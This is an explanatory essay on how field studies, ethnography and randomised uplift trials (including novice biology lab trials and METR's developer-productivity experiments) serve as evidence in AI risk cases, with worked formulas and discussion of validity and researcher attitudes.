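# Field studies and ethnography as evidence in AI harm assessment

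## What a risk case has to show, and how field research differs from lab testing

Field research on AI harm studies people in the settings where they use AI systems or where other people's use of AI affects them, such as offices, classrooms, chat apps and criminal forums. Some field studies are experiments, and others involve watching, reading or asking questions. Ethnography, the slowest kind, means observing people in their own setting for a long time, usually with interviews, to learn what they do and why. Developers and regulators have so far relied more on lab evaluations, which test an AI model on set tasks under controlled conditions, with or without human users. A lab evaluation can show that a model writes a convincing scam email, but field research is needed to find out whether anyone sends it, how many people receive it, and what they lose.

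Field research and lab testing can both provide evidence for a risk case, which is a structured argument about how much harm an AI system is likely to cause and whether that harm is acceptable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the better-known "safety case" as a structured argument that a system is safe in a given context. A risk case, by contrast, can conclude that the risk is acceptable or that it isn't. It helps to keep the estimate of harm separate from the judgement about whether it is acceptable. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises it, companies that sign must analyse each risk and then decide whether it is acceptable before they deploy. The methods for the analysis include model evaluations, monitoring after release and gathering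 "model-independent information". Field research can contribute a good deal to the last two.

The developer Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports, which are close to risk cases, every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the reports to set out the threats considered, the evidence on how the models behave, the safeguards and their effectiveness, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it excludes ordinary fraud. It lists capability and alignment evaluations as evidence, plus other evidence "as appropriate", so a report could satisfy that wording without any field research.

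The estimate starts from a threat model, a description of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what they would need at each step. In one kind of online fraud, for example, a small group poses on dating sites as a widowed engineer working abroad. The group needs profiles and photographs, then many hours of chat in the victim's language, then a pretext for asking for money. Finally, it needs a bank account that nobody can trace to the group and a way to move the money on before the bank freezes it. A chatbot can clearly help with the chat, but it is much less clear that it can help with the bank account. If most such schemes fail at the bank account, better chat may make little difference.

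### From a threat model to a number

Murray and colleagues build their models of misuse from four factors. Multiplied together, they give:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In a hypothetical case, a thousand fraudsters each approach 200 people a year, 1 percent of the approaches succeed, and a success costs the victim $5,000 on average. That makes 200,000 approaches, 2,000 successes and $10 million of harm a year.

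AI can change every one of these factors. It can bring in people who previously lacked the skill. Underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill needed for cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. AI can also let one person keep up twenty conversations instead of at most four, make each conversation more persuasive, and help the fraudster pick richer victims or deceive them for longer. If the chatbot multiplies attempts by five but its slightly stilted messages halve the success rate, harm still rises from $10 million to $25 million. An evaluator who measured only the success rate would wrongly conclude that AI had made fraudsters less effective.

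Lab tests mainly provide evidence about the third factor. The researcher sets a task and counts how many participants complete it, which gives an estimate of the chance of success under lab conditions. Because the researcher chooses how many people take part and how often they try, the test can't show how many fraudsters there are or how often they will try. Timing the work gives some idea of how many extra attempts are possible, but not of whether fraudsters would spend the saved hours on more victims.

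There is some evidence that the other three factors matter in practice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the paper by Murray and colleagues, applies their method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine, the estimated risk was higher than the baseline without AI, and all four factors contributed to the increase, with none playing the key role. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and that caution seems right. The method asks experts, and language models standing in for experts, to estimate a factor given the hardest task an AI system could solve from a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks because reports of AI incidents are still scarce, and trials with human participants are expensive and soon out of date. This is a sensible way to estimate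 an attack's chance of success, but a coding problem gives experts little basis for estimating the number of criminals.

A risk case should settle its baseline at the start, because "marginal risk" is used in different ways. Murray and colleagues estimate the risk without AI and then the risk with it, and call the difference marginal risk. Anthropic uses the term for the risk a model adds compared with a world in which other companies' AI systems are available anyway. The same model can add a lot of risk by the first measure and almost none by the second, so anyone judging a risk case should check which one it uses.

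The other problem is the use of averages. Multiplying the averages of the four factors gives the right total only if the factors are uncorrelated, and among criminals they probably are correlated. Suppose that 900 of the thousand fraudsters are amateurs who make 100 approaches a year with a 0.5 percent success rate, while 100 are professionals who make 1,100 approaches with a 5.5 percent success rate. The average fraudster still makes 200 approaches and has a success rate of 1 percent. But the amateurs now have 450 successes and the professionals 6,050, for a total of $32.5 million, more than three times the figure from the averages. Running the calculation separately for each group and adding the results avoids this error, but it requires knowing what the groups are, which researchers can learn by studying fraudsters.

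Plenty of AI harms involve no malicious actor. A user becomes dependent on a chatbot for company, or a programmer who leans on a coding assistant gradually forgets how to debug. Nobody is attempting anything, so "attempts per actor" has no meaning. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method fits diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A parallel version serves better here:

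expected harm = people exposed × chance of harm per person × severity

In another hypothetical case, a million programmers use an assistant, 5 percent of them lose skills they would otherwise have kept, and each needs 40 hours to regain them. The harm is then two million hours. Each term in this calculation has to be defined. "Exposed" could mean anyone with an account or only people who use the assistant daily. The chance must be the excess over what would have happened without AI, since people forget skills anyway. Severity needs a unit, and hours of retraining would understate the harm if the forgotten skill was spotting faults in a hospital's software.

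A lab test fits this second formula even less well than the first. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs, or first-order effects, from the longer-term consequences of people using it, or second-order effects. Dependence and loss of skill are second-order effects, and a single session is too short for either to develop. Yet most measurement has focused on the system. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers. About 57 percent of the measures assessed the model, 43 percent its output, and 25 percent the interaction between users and output (a measure could count under more than one heading). The search ended in August 2023, so the balance may have shifted since.

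### What each method observes, and when

In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare current AI evaluation to a clinical trial, and the missing evidence to epidemiology and the monitoring of drugs already on the market. They point out that a city planner cannot use trial results to predict how a virus will spread through a particular school system. The comparison also holds for timing, since trials come before a drug goes on sale and most of the other evidence comes after.

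Before release, a developer can run lab evaluations and uplift trials. Uplift is how much an AI system changes what people can do, compared with what they would otherwise use. An uplift trial measures this by randomly assigning people to do a set task with or without the system. One limit of these trials is that they often rely on proxy participants, such as students, in place of the group of interest, because researchers cannot recruit a fraud gang or a terrorist cell.

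Some evidence about people is also available before a system's release, because it concerns the world before the system arrived. Researchers interview people who have worked in a criminal trade or a weapons programme, and reconstruct past programmes from documents and testimony. They learn where such efforts got stuck, and so which steps an AI system would have to make easier. Researchers also study online forums where offenders discuss tools, prices and failures. These studies can describe a trade before AI enters it and later detect early signs of adoption, when members start trying a new tool and complaining about it.

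Most field methods need a system that people are already using. A field experiment assigns people at random, as an uplift trial does, but researchers observe what changes in their real work or lives over weeks or months. In a natural experiment, who gets AI depends on circumstances rather than on the choices of the people studied. The usual example is a phased rollout, in which a company cannot supply all its staff at once and those still waiting form a largely unplanned comparison group.

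In a diary study, people record their experiences repeatedly, close to the time they happen. This catches gradual changes in habit or mood that they would misremember in an interview six months later. Deployment data are records of a system's ordinary use, such as conversation logs. They are available from the day of release and can cover millions of users, but they end when the user closes the window, often before any harm occurs. Ethnography takes the longest, and its strength is showing how people organize their work around a tool, including who checks its output, which rules people quietly ignore, and what they stopped doing once it arrived.

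After harm has occurred, evidence can come from incident records, which collect cases where an AI system contributed to damage, and threat reports, in which a developer, security firm or authority describes misuse it has detected. Both cover real events, but only those that somebody noticed and chose to report, so they can miss competent fraudsters, who try to avoid detection.

A company must therefore usually decide whether to release a new system before the most realistic evidence about it exists. It can use field evidence from an earlier model, release the system in stages and monitor its effects, or commit to revising its risk case as evidence comes in. Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a schedule separate from its model releases, which at least allows for such revisions.

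### Three kinds of validity

A more realistic study is not necessarily better evidence. Methodologists distinguish three kinds of validity, and a study can have one but lack another. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift trials, and in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* they sorted the problems with such trials by the kind of validity affected. The interviews include an example of each.

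A study has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. One expert preparing a cybersecurity study with proxy attackers worried that the practice environment did not resemble real networks. If it does not, the study measures skill at the exercise, however carefully the researchers run it.

Internal validity is whether a study's comparison shows cause and effect among the people studied. The standard worry here is that the control group will cheat. People told to use only a search engine can open a chatbot in another tab, whereas the control group in a drug trial can't easily get the drug. If enough of them do this, they perform about as well as the group given the chatbot, and a system that gives real help to wrongdoers looks harmless.

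External validity is whether a result holds for other people, places and times. One study of AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. The students' results may be sound and still not hold for a lawyer with twenty years' experience and a paying client.

Field research tends to have higher external validity than lab testing but lower internal validity. Paskov and colleagues report that participants in longer, more realistic studies are more likely to share tools and tricks across groups, while short, tightly controlled studies protect the comparison between groups but may not reflect real use. A real setting also doesn't guarantee construct validity. For example, a log may contain a user's request for a romantic message to a stranger, but counting that request as attempted fraud is a guess. Field studies are also especially open to selection bias, which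 arises when the people or cases observed differ systematically from those missed. Fraudsters who agree to an interview may well be the ones who were caught or who like to boast.

### What researchers accept as evidence

A risk case has to persuade people, and AI researchers disagree about which of these methods should be persuasive. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Among those surveyed, 32 worked mainly in technical fields, 26 in sociotechnical fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction, 25 in governance, and 10 in philosophy or ethical theory.

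Respondents in every field rated research with human subjects as more useful to their work than their current practice reflected. Bo and colleagues found a clear preference for field studies over lab studies, but no significant difference in preference between quantitative and qualitative work, experiments and observation, or broad and specialised samples. Respondents can say they would like to do more fieldwork without committing to it, but the direction of their preference is still informative.

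Respondents disagreed when they rated specific methods for specific risks. The four risks were loss of programming skill, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions in courts and hiring, and human extinction. For each, respondents rated methods that involve people, such as testing employees' programming over time, and methods that do not, such as an automated benchmark. Sociotechnical researchers favoured the methods that involve people by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. This margin was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, 0.38 smaller for low-risk scenarios, and 0.33 smaller for future harms.

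Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers "undervalue" human methods. The survey shows that they value these methods less than sociotechnical researchers do, but it does not establish that the sociotechnical researchers are right. For extinction, the options included interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI systems and using interpretability research to examine how a system makes its decisions. Someone could prefer the second without being prejudiced. A smaller advantage for human methods on future harms is also to be expected, because there are no users to study yet.

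Interviewees explained these doubts in more detail. A technical researcher in industry said that developers update models too often for human studies to keep up. Another thought that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, and considered findings from undergraduates and online crowdworkers less relevant. A third technical researcher complained that written accounts of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, are often too thin for others to reproduce. A policy manager at a non-profit also called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed".

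A sociotechnical researcher countered that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if one asks the right questions and works carefully. That depends on what one wants to learn. Ten interviews with fraudsters cannot give a success rate. But if eight of the ten explain, without prompting, that their schemes collapse when the bank freezes an account, then a threat model based only on persuasive messages has probably left out a step, and collecting more persuasion scores will not reveal the omission. Qualitative work is strongest before measurement begins, when researchers decide which factors to consider and what counts as harm. Technical researchers made a similar point. One said that the hard part is defining a bad output, and that their own work had simply assumed a definition.

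Respondents ranked lack of time as the biggest barrier, followed by funding and access to participants, with no significant difference between fields. One interviewee had lost a grant and abandoned a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. A governance researcher estimated that fieldwork can take ten times as long and yield a smaller sample, because so much depends on partnerships. Non-profits and companies often have no ethics board to approve a study with human subjects, and several junior researchers said their supervisors had steered them away from such work. These barriers make the shortage of field evidence a poor guide to its value.

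The survey has its own selection problem, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and through their own networks. More than nine in ten respondents worked in North America or Europe, and only seven of the 93 worked in industry, where developers make release decisions. The interviewees volunteered and probably already favoured human research. Bo and colleagues infer that the divide between fields is wider than they measured, because the sharpest sceptics stayed away. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning, AI researchers at large probably agree less strongly than these 93 that human research is valuable.

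## What uplift trials and lab evaluations establish, and where they stop

Most lab evaluations test a model without any human user. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from a wet lab, where scientists run experiments with biological samples. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested a harder skill in *LabBench*. They gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, hid what the lab did next, and graded each agent's proposal against the lab's choice. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met just over 40 percent of the criteria. This score measures agreement with the lab, which may not always have chosen well. More importantly for a risk case, neither test shows what a person could do with the model's help, as an uplift trial can.

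### How an uplift trial works

The researchers start from a threat model and choose one pathway through it, such as a beginner trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They may have no full list to choose from, because most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a system, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). They can therefore end up choosing a pathway because it is well known or easy to stage.

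No ethics board would let volunteers make a dangerous virus, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used five harmless stand-in tasks that call on similar skills: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence.

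The participants are also stand-ins. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant lab experience. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so "novice" here means someone new to lab work who may know a fair amount of biology.

The result of an uplift trial depends on what the control group can use. In this trial, one group could use the ordinary internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. If the control group had worked from textbooks alone, the same models would probably have looked more useful.

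Researchers also fix the main outcome in advance, so they can't later pick whichever result looks best. Hong and colleagues chose the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. They then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Random assignment means talent, patience and prior knowledge differ between the groups only by chance.

The study ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The team blocked AI tools for the internet group, kept the two groups in separate spaces, and mixed their samples so that the assessors could not tell which group had made them. After the study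 ended, but before learning who had been in which group, the team lowered the threshold for virus production because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one.

### The result, and what it leaves open

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

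The AI group did better than the internet group at four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. But excluding people after random assignment weakens the comparison, because those who keep attending with an AI may differ from those who keep attending without one.

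Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. Because so few people had finished, the team then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated the uplift on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85 percent that AI helped. The researchers did not plan this analysis beforehand, so it calls for caution, but it is probably the better guide to the size of the effect because it uses far more of the data than a comparison of the nine successes. The estimate applies to a single task, so a risk case can't use 1.42 as the uplift for a whole chain of tasks.

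The null result on the main outcome rules out less than it seems to. The team assumed success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and chose a sample size that would give a 90 percent chance of detecting that gap. The tasks proved much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

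The trial does exclude the very large effect that many experts expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate prediction, before they knew the results. The median forecast was 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The data clearly rule out a success rate of 27 percent, but not a rise from 6.6 to 17 percent. Among a thousand novices, that rise would mean about a hundred more who could do the work.

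### Why the novices failed, and what newer models change

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think less of the help they got. The novices may have lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice, and perhaps no chatbot could have supplied it, but these findings don't establish that.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reexamined the AI group's chat transcripts and lab notebooks and found another cause. The models had often given bad advice at a step that requires no manual skill. In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing anything by hand. The original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to finish, so manual skill looked like the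 obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who had tried something that could have worked, of whom 12, or 41 percent, succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If better advice had put all 60 people on the right track and the 41 percent rate had held, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That number is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice were presumably more able than the rest. The figures also cover only the AI group, so they don't give a new estimate of uplift. Still, they make it hard to treat the 2025 result as a lasting fact about novices.

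Models of the same generation helped novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer, where manual skill doesn't matter. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The ten people who did the written problems also alternated between AI and no AI in a fixed order, without random assignment.

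Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. An uplift trial measures a model and its user together, so a poor result may reflect either. The two trials used different tasks and measures, so 4.16 and 1.42 should not be compared too closely. But the trials suggest that a good score on an on-screen test is weak evidence of success in a laboratory.

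Both trials relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, which are now generations behind. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7 percent of an AI group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. They did not have the reanalysis of the transcripts, which makes the 7 percent look low. A risk case for a current model can use the 2025 trial as a baseline for what novices manage on their own, but not as evidence that the model gives them little help.

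### Practical limits and their remedies

A repeat with newer models would face many of the same difficulties. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had worked on 16 studies, six of them in biology. The studies had a median of 110 participants, and seven included some attempt to gauge worst-case misuse.

Proxy participants have different motives, incentives and constraints from the people who would commit the misuse being studied. One interviewee suggested asking specialists, before a trial starts, how well the participants and tasks represent real misuse and what each possible result would imply. This takes little effort and stops people from reinterpreting the result afterwards. But nobody can check the specialists' opinions of the proxy against the people it represents.

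The same interviewee warned that a trial which finds no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Several practitioners wanted organisations to build shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the work of covering more pathways. Paskov and colleagues warn that researchers might then converge on whatever is easy to measure. Some pathways are also much harder to test in a trial than a beginner's lab work. To test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new, researchers must recruit expert teams and decide what counts as success at a task nobody has done before.

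Models also change during a study. One cybersecurity team had planned to use a public model, but it started refusing far more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone receives an update at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. Hong and colleagues accepted this and gave their AI group GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as the models came out. Alternatively, the developer can keep a fixed version available, but this gives the developer some influence over research on its own product, and the fixed version may be out of date by the time the results appear.

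To prevent or detect AI use in the control group, practitioners monitor participants, schedule the groups at different times, or let people admit to cheating at the end without penalty. Hong and colleagues issued restricted laptops and blocked AI sites on the network. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Paying people for success makes them try harder, as a real offender might, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. As AI spreads into search engines and other everyday tools, a control group without any AI resembles fewer and fewer real people.

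The limit that matters most for a release decision is that users become more skilled over time. An interviewee at an AI company thought that a complete beginner might gain little from AI today but succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can train participants, test their skill, or randomise separately within skill levels, but training adds to the cost and makes participants less typical of beginners. Hong and colleagues gave participants four hours of training, and those who used the models more during the trial were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Training also cannot reproduce what people will have learned from each other two years after a model's release, which is often what a safety team wants to know.

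*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) turns many of these remedies into 33 guidelines. Under these guidelines, researchers should fix the model version, monitor whether participants keep to their assigned condition, and state which people and settings the result covers. The guidelines address construct, internal and external validity, as well as statistical conclusion validity (whether the data are strong enough for the claim), which is where the novice trial was weakest. The final principle is openness, which has four levels, from disclosing what the researchers did to having others repeat the work.

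Kelly and colleagues also advise researchers to accept a new causal claim only if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 200 trials when AI has no effect. The usual threshold is 1 in 20. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but in safety work missing a real effect is usually worse. Under the stricter threshold, the novice trial would have needed about 75% more participants to keep its planned chance of detecting the expected effect. Their advice to report an effect's size with its interval is more useful for estimating risk, because the interval shows how large an effect the trial could have missed.

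### Why developers should still run trials

Despite these problems, trials show cause and effect better than any other method. In the novice trial, people who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used it lightly. This could mean that AI was useless, but people who are stuck probably ask more questions, and a researcher with only the chat logs couldn't separate the two explanations. A survey would have been no more reliable, because by the end the internet group had become more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group had become less convinced that it did.

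Paskov and colleagues note that uplift studies, despite their name, do not always find an improvement, and cite METR's 2025 experiment with experienced programmers as an example.

The other advantage is that a developer can, in principle, run a trial before release. One of the novice trial's designers, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), explains that this is difficult in practice because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The novice trial took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models appeared. Skilled staff are scarcer than money for this work. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million that METR gives for two leading biology benchmarks.

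METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside the quick benchmarks that developers apply to every model, to check whether the benchmarks still predict anything about people. The proposal only works if the developer can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic acted on such evidence when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the company's own trials found notable uplift for novices on the acquisition of biological weapons, and that this contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic used the result to trigger precautions, which requires weaker evidence than estimating harm would. Because small trials easily miss real effects, a reassuring result from one would be poor grounds for reducing protection, even though a worrying result can justify increasing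 it.

Outsiders have trouble judging evidence of this kind. Developers report their tests of a model in a system card, and Paskov and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4 as an example of one that omits key details of method for safety reasons. One of their interviewees complained that readers of such cards often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an operation. Readers also need to check what "uplift" means, because Kelly and colleagues found that OpenAI had used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants.

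### What no trial can measure

A better trial could close some of these gaps by using current models, more participants and more practice time. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A future team could instead ask people to plan and carry out a harmless project from beginning to end. It could also recruit trained biologists.

More funding would not close some other gaps. Researchers can randomly assign a tool but not the wish to cause an epidemic, so a trial can't measure how many people would try to cause one. It also doesn't show how many of those people would turn to AI. Hong and colleagues gave their participants unfiltered models and training in how to use them, but a real plotter may distrust chatbots or worry that the company keeps records. A trial could offer AI and count who accepts, but if the participants were students,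 it would measure uptake only among students.

Persistence is just as hard to reproduce. Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Someone acting alone and in secret might give up after the first failed experiment or carry on for years. AI could keep a discouraged person going, or waste months of their time with bad advice, and an eight-week study with paid attendance would miss both effects.

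The participants also worked alone, with email and messaging blocked, whereas real groups divide the work, recruit people with skills they lack, and sometimes break up. Nobody was trying to stop the volunteers, so no supplier refused an order, no AI company suspended an account, and no colleague became suspicious. Researchers could add a simulated supplier or bank, but real defenders adapt over months to what offenders do.

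The survey by Parry and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much such factors matter. They asked forecasters for the probability that, in 2028, people would cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. When the forecasters imagined a new trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median rose to 0.7 percent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore little more than doubled the estimated risk.

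The forecasters' definition included accidental leaks from laboratories, which may help explain the difference. If, hypothetically, accidents and other routes that don't depend on novices' skill made up 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3 percent risk, that part would stay the same. The remaining 0.1 points would grow fivefold to 0.5, for a total of 0.7 percent. The trial's ratio should therefore apply only to the part of the risk that depends on novices' skill. Multiplying the whole estimate by five would give 1.5 percent, about twice the forecasters' figure.

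## Running field experiments at work, in schools and on public opinion

Field experiments give the best evidence available on what AI changes in ordinary life, provided people stick to the conditions they were randomly assigned. Often they don't, because they share tools, ignore them or refuse to work without them. Researchers make most of their design choices to deal with this problem.

### Tasks, people or whole groups

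Randomising single tasks requires the fewest participants. Each programmer does some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in talent between programmers largely cancel out. This works well for speed, which researchers can measure one task at a time, but badly for harms that build up. A programmer who is forgetting how to debug will also debug worse in the tasks without AI, so comparing the two sets of tasks won't reveal the loss.

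To detect slow harms, researchers have to randomise people, but people in the two groups may then influence each other. Students pass on answers, and a programmer without AI may spend time correcting a colleague's AI-written code. Randomising whole classes or teams keeps the groups apart but requires a much larger sample.

The sample has to grow because members of a group resemble each other. Twenty students in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so they provide less information than twenty students drawn from all over a city. The required sample grows by a factor of

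1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between groups. Suppose a trial has 50 classes of 20 students, and 15 percent of the variation in test scores lies between classes. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.15 = 3.85, so the 1,000 students are worth about 260 randomised individually. Doubling the class size to 40 adds another 1,000 students but raises the effective number only to about 290. Doubling the number of classes raises it to about 520. Anyone judging such a study should therefore look for the number of groups before the number of people. Adjusting for earlier grades can reduce the penalty, because it removes some of the differences between classes.

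### Offering AI when nobody has to use it

Researchers can give one group access to a tool and withhold it from the other, or leave access open to everyone and encourage only one group to use it. Either way, some people ignore the offer, and some in the comparison group find a tool on their own.

Take a hypothetical employer that offers a coding assistant to a random half of its 2,000 programmers. A year later, 70 percent of that half use an assistant, and so do 30 percent of the others, who bought their own. On a debugging test without AI, the half with the offer scores 2 points lower on average. These 2 points are the effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. To get the effect on people who use AI because of the offer, one divides by the difference in use:

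2 points ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = 5 points

The division relies on two assumptions. The offer must affect debugging only through use of the assistant, which would be false if it came with a training day on debugging. The offer also must not cause anyone to avoid AI who would otherwise have used it. Even if both assumptions hold, the 5 points apply only to the 40 percent whom the offer swayed. The 30 percent who would have used AI anyway are not covered, and they may be the heaviest users, with the most skill to lose.

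A risk case about a company-wide rollout should use the 2-point figure, because multiplying the 5-point figure by everyone who received the offer would overstate the loss by a factor of 2.5.

### When everyone will get the tool

If an employer has promised an AI tool to all staff, researchers can still randomise the order in which offices get it, for example by drawing lots to decide which of twelve offices starts each month. The comparison ends when the last office starts, so a twelve-month rollout cannot reveal a loss of skill that takes two years to appear.

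If managers choose the order of adoption themselves, researchers have a natural experiment at best. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in the firms that had adopted with changes in other firms over the same period. This method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. The assumption fails if, for example, firms tend to adopt AI just after hiring ambitious new managers.

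Chen and Stratton found that AI tools made coding more productive but did not raise the firms' software output by as much. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision. An experiment that timed only the programmers using AI would have missed this added burden on reviewers. Finding out whether the reviewers also worked harder as a result would take research inside the workplace.

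### How METR's design broke down

METR's experiments on programmers, which randomised tasks, are a useful example of a careful design that stopped working within a year. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Fixing the list first matters because AI can inflate the usual measures of output. A programmer may write longer code, or split one change into three, without getting more done.

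Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Their error is a good reason to distrust a risk case that relies on users' own estimates of how AI affects them. The slowdown result itself is dated, because the developers used early-2025 tools. They also knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending the result to other settings or later models.

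*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

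Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Other developers declined to join, probably in part because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that people submit, and some developers withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

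Further problems arose after the tasks were assigned. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken.

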